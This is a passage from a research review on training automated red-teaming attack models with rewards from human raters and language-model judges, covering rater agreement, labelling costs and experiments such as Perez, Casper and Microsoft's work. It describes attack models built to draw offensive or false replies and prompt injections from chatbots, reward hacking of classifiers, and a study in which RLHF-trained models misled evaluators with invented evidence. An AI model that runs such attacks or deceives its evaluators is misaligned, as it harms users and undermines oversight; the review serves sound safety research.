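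The results in *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) do not support its claim that about 90% of attacks are invalid or ambiguous. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) repeats the claim as a reason to screen attacks before paying people to read them. Wang, Xu and colleagues built their benchmark from attacks on five language tasks. Of every 100 successful attacks, automatic filters removed 60 to 80, mainly because the text failed to fool two other classifiers or changed too many words. Neither fault means that a person would find the text invalid. Five people rated each remaining text. Of these texts, 30% to 40% were dropped because fewer than four raters agreed, and 20% to 30% because the raters agreed on a different label. Taking the middle of each range, people clearly saw a changed label in only 7 or 8 of the original 100 attacks and were divided on about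 10 more.

### How often raters agree, and why they don't

The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each rater used every label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. Suppose two raters each call 90% of attacks valid. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the texts. If they agree on 91%, kappa is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two raters.

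Raters' agreement on the raw attacks in *Adversarial GLUE* was low, with Fleiss' kappa averaging 0.26 on sentiment and ranging from 0.11 to 0.38 across the five tasks. All the raters had qualified by labelling at least 85% of a set of ordinary sentences correctly, so the attacks themselves were probably a large part of the reason. After Wang and colleagues kept only texts to which at least four of five raters gave the original label, kappa ranged from 0.44 to 0.67. Selecting texts for agreement is bound to raise kappa, so the increase is weak evidence about the raters.

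Finer scales produce more disagreement, some of it trivial. Morris and colleagues had ten workers rate each attack by choosing one of five options, and an average of 5.09 workers chose the most popular one. Ten people choosing at random would average about 3.8. But "agree" and "strongly agree" count as different answers in the 5.09 figure, so it overstates how divided the workers were.

Low agreement can come from inattentive raters, unclear instructions or real differences in what people value. Inattention is the easiest to deal with. Of the 330 people Pfründer and colleagues recruited to write attacks, 37 failed at least two of three simple attention checks. In *Elephant in the Room* (2020), workers first had to score 80% on a quiz of ten questions with known answers, and every later page of ten questions included one with a known answer. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural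 Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), workers also scored the similarity of two identical texts, so any score below the maximum was the rater's error. The paper suggests that identical film reviews were harder to recognise because of their length. Screening raters with known answers is fairer than dropping those who disagree with the majority, which would also remove careful people with unusual opinions.

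Unclear instructions affect careful raters too. Morris and colleagues warn against a ready-made crowdsourcing questionnaire that asks how "similar" two sentences are. People tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if one changed word reverses the meaning. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, had judges choose between "similar", "ambiguous" and "dissimilar". It is better to ask whether the changes preserve the meaning. When the label is what matters, it is better still to have raters label the new text without seeing the original.

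Raters may also understand a question the same way but set different thresholds. *Anecdoctoring* (2025), a study of automated red teaming in several languages and places, includes a human check of 200 model replies. On the Indian sample, one reviewer agreed perfectly with the automatic judge while the other was much stricter. Counting scores of 3 and above as successes, instead of 4 and above, raised kappa to 0.985. The two reviewers apparently saw the same differences between replies but disagreed about how much compliance counts as a success. Worked examples of a 3 and a 4 might have resolved that disagreement, though a third reviewer would not have. The kappa of 0.985 somewhat overstates the agreement, since the study itself used a different cutoff.

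The choice of annotator also affects how good an automatic checker appears to be. In *SECA* (2025), a language model and two annotators with a background in science or engineering judged whether rewritten questions had kept their meaning. Kappa for the same set of model answers was 0.735 against one annotator and 0.629 against the other.

Differences of value are harder to deal with, because nobody has made a mistake. Suppose 60% of people find a chatbot's reply offensive and 40% do not. A panel of three people picked at random will call it offensive by majority vote 65% of the time, so two such panels will contradict each other nearly half the time. A very large panel will almost always call it offensive, which removes the apparent noise but also hides the fact that 40% of people disagreed. A developer can record how the votes split instead of the majority verdict, or decide beforehand whose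 judgement counts, as Roth and colleagues did when they asked annotators to read the financial news as an investor would.

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared native English speakers with people who had professional or limited proficiency. The groups did not differ significantly in how they labelled sentiment, but people with professional proficiency were right 64.6% of the time in spotting altered text, compared with 54.8% and 57.0% for the other two groups. This suggests that a reward for sounding natural would depend more on the choice of raters than a reward for keeping the label would.

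### What the labels cost

A single rating of a short text is cheap:

| Study | Task | Pay | Approximate cost of one item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Compare an attack with its original | $0.06 per label | $0.06 |
| Mozes and colleagues | Rate 30 texts for sentiment or for naturalness | £1.50 | £0.05 |
| Pfründer and colleagues | Rate ten stories against their summaries | £9 an hour, median 9.5 minutes | £0.14 |
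| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Answer questions on 18 texts or pairs of texts | £3 | £0.17 |

These prices are not directly comparable. Thirty full-length film reviews would take nearly half an hour to read at an ordinary speed, so the raters in the study by Mozes and colleagues either skimmed them or earned well under £5 an hour. The times reported by Pfründer and colleagues and by Dyrmishi and colleagues average about a minute per item.

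Writing attacks takes people far longer than rating them. Mozes and colleagues paid participants $12.40 for writing tasks that they estimated would take less than an hour. Participants took an average of 111 minutes over the four reviews in the main task alone, so they earned less than $7 an hour, though the average may include breaks. Each review took nearly half an hour, the success rate was 48.8%, and only 58% of the successes kept the original sentiment, so each valid attack took about 100 minutes.

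Crowdsourcing prices also leave out the cost of expertise. The annotators in *SECA* could use Google and Wikipedia while they judged technical questions, and the reviewers in *Anecdoctoring* needed to know the language and culture of the place they covered. *Anecdoctoring* used members of the research team as reviewers, as Roth and colleagues did for financial news, so the ratings budgets don't include their time.

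Reading harmful text can also strain raters. Dyrmishi and colleagues accepted only adults because their reviews came from open platforms and might contain inappropriate language. When the target is a chatbot, the replies raters must read can be much worse, and the attack model's training is supposed to make bad replies more frequent. Taking three votes on each reply also triples how often someone has to read it.

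The usual reason for taking several votes is that they correct individual mistakes. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Taking the majority vote of three raters instead of using one therefore raises accuracy from 80% to about 90%, at three times the price. Five raters would raise it to 94%. Some of the extra cost is avoidable, because a third vote can't change the result when the first two agree. Two such raters agree 68% of the time, so asking a third only when they disagree takes an average of 2.32 votes per text and produces the same majorities.

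It is a strong assumption that raters judge attacks independently. If a paraphrase misleads one reader, it will probably mislead the next for the same reason, and if all three raters make the same mistakes, three votes are no better than one. On texts that most people misread, a majority vote is less accurate than a single rater. If three raters each have a 40% chance of being right and err independently, their majority is right 35% of the time. When human votes determine the reward, an attack model can be rewarded for finding such texts.

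A stricter voting rule gives cleaner labels but discards more texts. *Adversarial GLUE* required at least four votes out of five. If there are two possible labels and independent raters are right 80% of the time, 74% of texts meet that threshold, and more than 99% of their labels are right. The other 26% split the raters three to two and are dropped. This loss may be acceptable for a benchmark, but it is more of a problem when the labels are used to train a reward model, which would see only easy cases and then have to score borderline attacks.

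The total bill depends mostly on the number of attacks. One training run with language models as judges produced 36,864 of them. Three ratings of each, at 30 seconds per rating, would take

36,864 × 3 × 30 seconds = 3,317,760 seconds

or about 920 hours. That is 23 weeks of full-time work for one person, and about £8,300 at £9 an hour. At the 57 seconds per rating that Pfründer and colleagues recorded, it would be about 1,750 hours and £15,800. The film-review runs of Roth and colleagues could produce eight times as many texts.

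A large AI company could afford these sums, but it would need raters available throughout the run. A second run with a different reward formula would produce new texts, which would need new ratings. Labels bought in advance can be used for many runs, which is a strong argument for training a reward model on them or using them to set a threshold. Morris and colleagues chose their passage threshold using 100 texts at each of five settings, with ten workers rating each text. The 5,000 labels would come to $300 at their rate, and the threshold could then be applied to any number of attacks.

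### Scores or comparisons

Comparisons remove one of the problems described above, that some reviewers score more strictly than others. A strict reviewer may give two replies scores of 2 and 3 where a lenient one gives them 4 and 5, yet both will say that the second reply is the more successful attack. Comparisons don't remove differences in what reviewers care about, since one person may prefer the more fluent paraphrase and another the more faithful one.

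In the T3 study, 28 crowd workers compared 600 pairs of attacks, each pair made from the same original text, while other workers answered questions about the texts. At least five workers judged each pair and chose the better-written text. They preferred the sentence-level version of the attack to the word-level version by about two to one on reviews and slightly more on question-answering passages. But the sentence-level attack was weaker. It left two review classifiers with accuracies of 36% and 19%, while the word-level attack reduced both to less than 4%. A reward model trained only on these choices would probably teach an attack model to write well but fail more often. Raters also have to be asked about the attack's success, or the reward has to include it separately.

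A comparison also takes longer than a score, because the rater reads two texts to give one answer. Twelve attacks on the same goal need twelve scores but form 66 possible pairs. A reward model can be trained on far fewer pairs, since two attacks that nobody has compared directly can each be compared with a third, but connecting all twelve takes at least 11. For attacks on classifiers, raters may prefer a text whose true label has changed, which makes the attack invalid. It therefore seems sensible to ask for each text's label first, which most people can give quickly, and to collect comparisons only for texts that kept the original label.

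### Choosing which attacks people see

Screening attacks automatically before people rate them saves money but risks discarding good ones. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested one such screen on 529 edits to reviews, rather than on attacks. Each edit was meant to change what the review said about food or service, and people had already judged that 89 of them failed to do so. An edit passed the screen only if two automatic judges both accepted it. The screen rejected 84% of the failures, which raised the share of correct edits from 83% to 94%. It also rejected half of the edits that people considered correct, so roughly 220 correct edits would have gone unrated if raters had seen only those that passed. Some of these had poor fluency or other changes of meaning that the human labels did not cover, so rejecting them was not always a mistake.

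Uncertainty sampling is another way to reduce rating time. An automatic judge labels the texts it is confident about, and people label the rest. Suppose the judge is confident that 80% of the 36,864 attacks are valid and unsure about the others. Having people rate only the uncertain 20%, three times each, takes about 184 hours instead of 920. These labels also tend to be more useful for retraining the judge, which learns little when a person confirms a prediction it made with 99% confidence.

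The doubtful attacks are not typical, however, so their ratings are a poor guide to the whole collection. If people find half of the doubtful 20% valid and the developer trusts the judge that the other 80% are valid, the estimated share of valid attacks is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%. If only three-quarters of the confident cases are really valid, the true share is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 70%. The human labels would be the same either way, because they cover only the doubtful attacks.

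People could measure the 75% by rating a random sample of the confident cases. Three ratings for each of 600 cases would take 15 hours and give the figure to within about 3.5 percentage points either way, apart from the raters' own mistakes. The developer needs a fresh sample as training goes on, because the attack model gets the most reward from texts that the judge confidently and wrongly calls valid, and uncertainty sampling never sends those to a person.

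## Training experiments with human labels in the reward

Human labels usually enter the reward through a classifier trained on them. In the 2022 experiment by Perez and colleagues, the classifier scored the target model's replies. It matched the human label 84.5% of the time on conversations like those in its training data, in which people tried to provoke chatbots.

The reward was −log(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. It has no upper limit. Raising p from 50% to 90% adds 1.6 to the reward, and raising it from 90% to 99% adds another 2.3. The attack model is therefore rewarded heavily for small increases in p on replies that the classifier would already have labeled offensive, even though a person reading the replies might not notice a difference.

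Training weighed this reward against the KL penalty. The penalty had a weight of α, and the part of the objective that depends on the reward had the remaining 1 − α. Before reinforcement learning began, Perez and colleagues had trained the attack model to imitate questions that had already drawn offensive replies. The table shows what each stage did to the replies and to the variety of the questions:

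| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Three-word sequences that are unique |
|---|---|---|
| Attack model before any training | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| After imitating successful questions | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Paid people | 11.7% | 69.1% |

Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 reduces the penalty for drifting, relative to the reward, by about a third, from 0.67 to 0.43. This tripled the share of offensive replies and removed more than half of the variety on this measure. The word "invisible" came to appear in 78% of the questions. Thousands of questions about being invisible reveal only one fault in the chatbot, which is that it gives offensive answers to such questions.

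The classifier that set the reward also counted the offensive replies, so these figures have the same weakness as the success rates Roth and colleagues reported. False positives distort the lowest figures most. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, those mistakes would make up about half of the 3.7% of replies it flagged before training.

A classifier can also learn something from human labels that no labeller intended. Perez and colleagues noticed that their classifier flagged the attack model's questions as offensive 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. In the labelled conversations, the person trying to provoke the other always spoke first, so offensive remarks were 3.5 times as common in odd-numbered turns, and the classifier had learned to use position as a clue. Putting "Hello" before each question, so that the question no longer came first, cut the number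 of questions flagged by a factor of 3.5. The mistake affected a side measurement and not the reward, but the classifier would have learned it even if every label had been correct.

In *No Offense Taken*, Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023) repeated the experiment with much smaller, publicly available models. The share of offensive replies rose from 1.67% to 68.91%, and 83% of the trained model's lines contained the same sexual word. This was partly due to an earlier stage of training, in which the attack model imitated a set of questions where that word was already common. After imitation alone, 42.05% of the replies were offensive. For another version that had imitated a different set, reinforcement learning raised the share only from 3.71% to 4.15%. In these runs, reinforcement learning mostly amplified what the starting model already did.

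### Labelling the target's own statements

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, pointed out a more basic problem with using an existing classifier. If developers can already recognise failures automatically, they can filter them out of the target's training data or its output, and an attack model adds little. Casper and colleagues therefore began without a classifier and paid people to label text the target had written. The target was text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and they looked for false statements.

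They asked GPT-3 for various kinds of facts, removed sentences that did not look like factual claims, and used clustering to pick a varied set of 20,000. Contractors labelled each statement as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither, according to what a typical adult would think. "Neither" covered opinions, vague or ungrammatical sentences, sentences that lacked context, and facts that few people know. All contractors had to answer six test questions correctly first, and they were paid at least $20 an hour. If each label took 15 seconds, which is a guess, the 40,000 labels would have cost about $3,300.

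Two people labelled each statement. They chose the same label for 60.5% of the statements. On 11.7%, one chose "true" and the other "false", and on the remaining 27.7%, only one of them chose "neither". Kappa is roughly 0.3, which is about as low as the figures for unscreened attacks in *Adversarial GLUE*, although the statements here were ordinary.

Casper and colleagues merged the two labels for each statement into one. A statement counted as true or false if at least one person chose that label and the other did not choose the opposite. It counted as "neither" if both people chose "neither" or if one chose true and the other false. Under this rule, 60% of statements were labeled true, 22% false and 18% neither. The two people contradicted each other on 11.7% of all statements, so these disagreements made up about two-thirds of the "neither" category. Only about 6% of all statements got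 "neither" from both people.

The labels also record people's beliefs, which are sometimes wrong. The contractors labelled as true the common misconception that camels store water in their humps, and labelled as "neither" the correct statement that the blue whale is the largest animal ever to have lived. An attack model rewarded according to these labels gains nothing by eliciting a popular myth, though a developer might well consider such a myth a worse failure than an absurdity that nobody would believe.

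Casper and colleagues then trained five classifiers on the labels. On statements held out from training, the classifiers correctly classified 90% of the true statements, 44% of the false ones and 19% of the "neither" ones. The contractors had labeled 22% of all statements false, so if the 44% rate held for the whole collection, the classifiers would have correctly flagged about 10% of all statements as false. They actually flagged 30%, so about two in three flags would have been wrong by the contractors' labels. The classifiers probably did better on the statements they had trained on, but even if they had caught every false statement, 8 of those 30 percentage points would still be mistakes.

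In a footnote, Casper and colleagues say that the classifiers' accuracy is not important as long as they provide a suitable reward. Even a poor classifier can push the attack model in the right direction if its mistakes are random, because they average out over thousands of scored attempts. But training makes the attack model produce more of whatever the classifiers wrongly label false, so the mistakes it encounters are not random. The accuracy figures don't measure how often this happens, so somebody has to look at the output.

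The attack model, a version of GPT-2, wrote the beginning of a text and GPT-3 continued it. The reward was the classifiers' confidence that the continuation was false, plus a bonus for variety that was larger when the embeddings of the prompts in a batch were less similar. Casper and colleagues trained two attack models this way. For comparison, they trained two more with classifiers based on CREAK, an existing dataset of about 11,500 claims labelled true or false, and two with classifiers based on ChatGPT's labels for the same 20,000 statements.

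| Labels behind the reward | Called false before training | Called false after training | What GPT-3's continuations were like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors (true, false, neither) | 30% | 74% | Fragments about US politics |
| CREAK (true, false) | 61% | 95% | Abuse and descriptions of violence |
| ChatGPT (true, false, neither) | 17% | 76% | Abuse, or strings of words resembling computer code |

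In each row, the same classifiers set the reward and produced the counts, so the three increases show only that training increased what it rewarded. As the last column shows, Casper and colleagues saw continuations on topics associated with political misinformation in the first case, but no tendency towards false statements in the other two.

The bonus for variety was necessary. Without it, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical. In a separate experiment on toxic text, leaving out the bonus produced prompts made almost entirely of two common words, and the attack also failed, since none of the continuations were toxic. However, Padmakumar and colleagues found that a diversity term made some of their runs collapse.

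Unlike the main experiment, the experiment on toxic text used an existing toxicity classifier in place of a human labeller. Casper and colleagues trained new classifiers on its labels, used those in the reward, and then counted successes with the original classifier. By this measure, toxic continuations rose from less than 1% to 31%, so an attack model trained on an imitation of the labeller can produce text that the labeller itself classifies as toxic. People would probably be harder to imitate, because the classifier always gives the same text the same label, and a toxicity probability of only 10% was enough for a text to count as toxic.

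### Whether the human labels made the difference

Casper and colleagues conclude that "human labels were key", and one reason they give is the third category. A classifier with only two categories must label every text true or false. A string of insults makes no claim, but if it resembles the false claims in the training data more than the true ones, the classifier labels it false and the attack model gets the reward. A classifier with the third category can put the insults there instead.

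This could explain the result with CREAK, but not the result with ChatGPT's labels, which had the same three categories as the contractors'. On held-out statements, the classifiers trained on ChatGPT's labels were right about 63% of those ChatGPT had labeled false and 58% of those it had labeled "neither", compared with 44% and 19% for the classifiers trained on the contractors' labels. The attack models still fooled them, with text unlike anything in the collection. ChatGPT's labels may have been more consistent and so easier to predict, but accuracy on ordinary statements was a poor guide to which classifiers the attack models would fool.

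The comparison with CREAK does not isolate the effect of human labels either, because CREAK's claims also came from people. CREAK differs from the contractors' labels in having two categories, fewer examples and sentences that the target did not write, and any of these could explain its failure.

The comparison with ChatGPT is better controlled because it and the contractors labelled the same statements using the same categories, though under different conditions. The contractors had definitions, more than a dozen worked examples and a qualifying test, and two of them judged each statement. ChatGPT got a one-sentence question and had to answer without explanation. It agreed with the contractors' merged labels on only 54% of the statements and put 38% of them in the "neither" category, compared with 18% for the contractors. Better instructions might have closed part of the gap. The model was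 GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about labels from current models.

There were only two runs for each kind of label. If two of the six runs were going to produce something resembling real falsehoods whatever labels they used, the chance that both would be the runs with the contractors' labels is 1 in 15. This suggests that the labels mattered, but a different outcome in a single run would have weakened this evidence.

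It is also doubtful that those two runs succeeded. Casper and colleagues judged the continuations by reading them and did not have people label them. Most of the ten they print break off midway or make no grammatical sense, and contractors had been instructed to label ungrammatical sentences as "neither". The labelled collection contained hardly any politics. Among the statements labelled false, none mentioned Republicans, and one each mentioned Democrats, Barack Obama and Russian politics. Casper and colleagues take this to mean that the classifiers had generalised and correctly recognised political falsehoods. It is at least as plausible that the attack model found a subject on which the classifiers had almost no training and gave unreliable answers.

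The contractors could have settled the matter by labelling 300 continuations from each of the three conditions, mixed together so that nobody knew which condition each came from. With two labels per continuation, this would have taken 1,800 labels, less than 5% of the number already bought.

Better evidence for human labels comes from ordinary text generation. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained versions of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone. One version learned from 5,000 human choices, each picking the best of four continuations. Another used a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews as its reward. For 77% of 1,024 passages, at least two of three labellers preferred the version trained on human choices. Here too, labels collected for the task worked better than an existing classifier for a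 related task, and this time people judged the results. But these judges came from the same pool of labellers who provided the training choices, which favours the first version.

Perez and Casper both used human labels only to score what the target wrote. Casper's contractors labelled the target's own statements, while Perez's classifier was trained on labels from an existing set of conversations with other chatbots. Nobody labelled the attack model's prompts, and the rewards reflected human judgement of those prompts only indirectly, through measures such as the KL penalty. As a result, many of the prompts that Casper and colleagues print repeat the names of parties and politicians in an order that no user would type. *Learning to Attack and Defend* does score the attack text, for coherence and faithfulness to the goal, but it uses a language model as the judge.

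### Preferences between attacks

A reward model trained on comparisons between attacks would fill this gap. Three searches of the preprint server arXiv on 6 December 2026 found no text attack model trained on people's pairwise preferences between attacks. The searches may have missed a paper, and companies may have done such work without publishing it.

Some papers use similar terms for comparisons that are made automatically. *ASTPrompter* (2024) describes its attack model as "preference-aligned", but the preferences come from ranking attacks by a numerical reward, not from human choices. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) builds a varied archive of attacks, replacing an old prompt with a new one if a language model judges the new one more effective. The model compares the two several times, with their order swapped to cancel any bias towards the first or second position, and the majority decides.

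*Rainbow Teaming* gives two reasons for comparing attacks instead of scoring them, and both would apply to human raters too. The first, which Paulus and colleagues also gave, is that language models are better at comparing than at scoring. The second is that once an attack gets the maximum score on a fixed scale, a better attack can't score higher. Roth and colleagues' capped reward had this limitation.

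Pairwise preferences have played a larger part in attacks on simulated robots. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attacked control agents, programs that move a robot arm based on sensor readings. The adversary makes small changes to the readings so that the agent does something it was not trained to do, such as closing a window it should open.

The training has several parts that run together. A labeller sees two short stretches of movement and picks the one closer to the intended behaviour. A reward model learns from these choices through the Bradley-Terry formula and trains a second controller to perform the behaviour directly. The adversary learns to alter the readings so that the target agent's actions match those of the second controller. Another component gives more weight to the moments that matter most for the attack.

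Attacks trained with more labels generally succeeded more often. The attack on an agent that opens drawers succeeded 65.7% of the time with 3,000 labels and 97.0% with 9,000. Bai and colleagues report this gain of 31.3 percentage points as a relative increase of 47.6%. In another task, success rose from 69.7% with 1,000 labels to 95.3% with 5,000, and was the same with 7,000.

A program supplied the labels in these measurements, although the paper refers to human preferences throughout. This "scripted teacher" used the true reward for the intended behaviour and always picked the stretch of movement that earned more, so its labels contained no mistakes and never reflected a different idea of the goal. If labellers pick the wrong option at random with probability e, a developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to get the same information. With mistakes in 20% of comparisons, that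 is 2.8 times as many, or 25,000 labels instead of the 9,000.

Learning the reward from comparisons made one attack method much less successful, even though the comparisons contained no errors. Bai and colleagues ran an older attack method twice, once with the true reward and once with a reward model trained on the same number of labels as their own method. Over the eight tasks in which the robot had to move an object to the wrong place, the older method succeeded 63% of the time on average with the true reward and 13% with the learned one. Their own method did much better than the older one with learned rewards, so the loss is not inevitable, but error-free comparisons do not guarantee a reward that every training method can use.

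Doing the same for text would be harder. In the robot attack, a fixed limit on how far the adversary may change each sensor reading ensures validity, so the human preferences only have to express what the target should do. A limit on edits does not ensure that a text attack is valid, so people would have to judge the attack itself, and nobody seems to have tested how well a reward model can learn that judgement.

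### How training exploits human judgement

Evidence on how rewards based on human judgement go wrong has to come from ordinary assistants and text generators, which developers have trained on such rewards for years. Attack models may behave differently, but the training methods are much the same.

The best early example is the other half of the GPT-2 experiment, in which Ziegler and colleagues trained the model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers picked the best of four summaries, and the largest runs used 60,000 such choices. The model learned to copy, and only 2.5% of the sentences in its news summaries did not appear in the article, compared with 96.7% in human-written reference summaries. The copying was somewhat selective. On Reddit, the model copied the start of the post 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post began with a greeting or another filler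 word.

The labellers preferred the trained model's copied summaries to the reference summaries in 84% of cases for news and 96% for Reddit. They preferred a program that returned the first three sentences to the trained model, by 60 to 40 on news and 55 to 45 on Reddit. The researchers disagreed with the labellers and thought the reference summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better.

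OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the company's own account of the work, offers two explanations for the copying. The first is that the instructions told labellers to penalise mistakes but did not mention copying, which is the easiest way to avoid mistakes. The researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model and found 29 from the trained model accurate, but only 6 from the untrained one. The second explanation is that labellers wanted to work quickly and could do so by choosing whichever summary copied the text. Copying would be a reasonable response to incomplete instructions under the first explanation, but a way of exploiting the labellers' shortcut under the second. Only the second can easily explain why labellers preferred copied summaries to accurate ones written by people.

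Something similar could happen to an attack model that rewrites sentences. If raters compare paraphrases and the instructions stress that the meaning must stay the same, their safest choice is the paraphrase that changes least. The reward would then favour near-copies with one or two altered words. Raters who work fast would probably approve these even when an altered word changes the meaning.

Ziegler and colleagues could see the mismatch because they had labelled some of the same examples. They agreed with one another about 60% of the time on which of four texts was best, compared with 25% by chance. They agreed with the hired labellers on 46% of Reddit summaries and 38% of the continuations in a positive tone. The researchers call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the people whose labels trained it, because a good result shows only that the model has learned to please those people.

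As a model changes during training, it writes text unlike anything the reward model was trained on, so Ziegler and colleagues kept sending new samples to labellers and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. With the same 60,000 labels, this beat labelling everything in advance by 64 to 36 on Reddit and 65 to 35 on news, though they warn that differences between single runs can be large. But labellers had to answer within about half an hour, which left little time for quality control, and the researchers often discovered only after a run that the labels had become worse. OpenAI recommended alternating between large batches of labelling and training instead. Casper and colleagues collected all their labels before training, and a second batch on the political continuations would have been the obvious next step.

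An accident in the project shows that a reward model for good text can also be used to train a model to write bad text. A programming mistake reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, in a way that kept the language natural. The labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else, and nobody noticed until training had finished. A developer who collects preferences about attacks should expect them to be just as reversible, and a model that ranks attacks by quality would also be useful to an attacker.

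The copied summaries were easy to recognise, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which people could not see what was wrong. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on a reward model built from human judgements.) Wen and colleagues trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct, with three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure approval and correctness separately.

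| Reward used in training | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model from users' comparisons of chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Reward model from people's judgements of answers and arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Whether a program passes the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the reward in the second row, people's judgements of the trained model were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

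The evaluators earned more for correct judgements, and those who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so their mistakes were not due to carelessness. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the models were trained, so a few gullible people cannot explain the result. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence and a consistent argument. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

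The reward in the programming experiment only approximated human labels. Wen and colleagues did not have enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs, saw that they mostly tried a couple of simple tests, and used such tests as the reward. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person's judgements and another's. The two question-answering rewards did come from people, and they produced larger increases in accepted mistakes.

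As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The problem therefore comes from rewarding human approval, which can differ from correctness, and not from reinforcement learning itself.

Attack models may be less prone to this when the raters' task is easy. The passages in the question-answering experiment ran to about 5,000 tokens, too long to check an answer against in three minutes. Deciding whether a one-sentence film review is favourable takes seconds. The risk is greater for financial news, where a slight change of wording can alter what an investor should think, and greater still for agents, where a rater may have to follow dozens of actions to see whether an attack worked.

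A developer can test for the problem by having a second group of people judge a random sample of the same attacks with much more time and, where it helps, more expertise. At any stage of training, some attacks that the first group accepted will fail this closer inspection. If the share that fails grows as training goes on, the attack model is learning to get past hurried readers.

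## Training experiments with language models as judges

A classifier trained on human labels recognises only the kind of failure that people labelled. Casper and colleagues bought 40,000 labels to train classifiers for false statements, and a developer who also wanted to find leaked addresses or unsafe code would have to buy more. A language model can judge replies without new labels by using a rubric, which is a written set of questions or scales. Rubrics are cheap enough to have a separate one for every goal, and several research teams have used them in place of human labels since 2024.

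### From labels to rubrics

For one of their tasks, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI trained an attack model for prompt injection. They used rubrics because no general classifier can recognise success at harmless goals such as making a chatbot urge its user to exercise every day. That advice may be a good answer to one user and a sign of a hijacked chatbot to another. They therefore had a language model write many goals, each with a criterion such as "urges daily exercise". During training, a language model judged whether each reply met the criterion, and the probability it gave to "yes" was the main part of the reward. With the simplest version of the method, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from about 2% before training to 32% after it, although the same criteria were used both to compute the reward and to count successes.

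In a second experiment, the attack model had to draw unsafe replies from the chatbot. People had some influence, because a language model derived the goals and criteria from human-written provocations. Beutel and colleagues averaged the rubric score with a score from OpenAI's moderation service, a general classifier for unsafe text. The moderation classifier counted 89% of the trained model's attacks as successes, but only 15% met the criteria for their goals.

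The averaging probably explains much of this. A reply that is certainly unsafe but has nothing to do with the goal scores 1 and 0, for an average of 0.5, so the attack model could get half the maximum reward without working on the goal. Multiplying the two scores, which Beutel and colleagues mention as an option, would have given that reply a reward of 0. Wong's spam experiment had the same weakness seven years earlier.

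### What the newer rewards measure

Microsoft's *Learning to Attack and Defend*, from June 2026, multiplies where Beutel and colleagues averaged. In the formula introduced earlier, GPT-4.1's grades for match with the goal (a), harm (c) and detail (d) give a reward of

a(c + d) / 200

The formula still adds the grades for harm and detail, so a high grade for one can make up for a low grade for the other. A reply with grades of 10 for fit to the goal, 0 for harm and 10 for detail gets a reward of 0.5. Such replies may be rare, since a reply that fully serves a harmful goal should also get a high grade for harm. Multiplying all three grades would reduce this reward to 0, but it would also cut the reward for a reply with grades of 8, 5 and 9 from 0.56 to 0.36, and an attack model that rarely succeeds early in training needs the partial credit.

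This formula scores only the target's reply. GPT-4.1 also grades the attack text for faithfulness to the goal (f), compliance with the strategy in the attack model's instructions (s) and coherence (h), and the prompt score is f(s + h) / 200. Because f multiplies the other two grades, a fluent prompt that has drifted to an easier goal gets a prompt score close to zero. The prompt score has half the weight of the reply score. Neither Perez nor Casper used a comparable score.

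The trainer rescales the scores before adding them. Suppose four attacks on the same goal have reply scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1, and prompt scores of 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.65. In both lists the fourth attack is 1.73 standard deviations above the average, so after rescaling, a difference of 0.05 in the prompt score counts for as much as a difference of 1 in the reply score, before the weights apply. This keeps a score with a wide range from drowning out one with a narrow range, but it also magnifies noise in the judge's scores. With f at 10, one more point for coherence is enough to raise the prompt score from 0.60 to 0.65.

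The Microsoft team trained the target alongside the attack model and measured how the rescaling affected the target. Attacks from one outside collection succeeded against the newly trained target 30.4% of the time without rescaling and 21.8% with it. The gap could easily be chance, because the three runs without rescaling had a standard deviation of 14.9 points.

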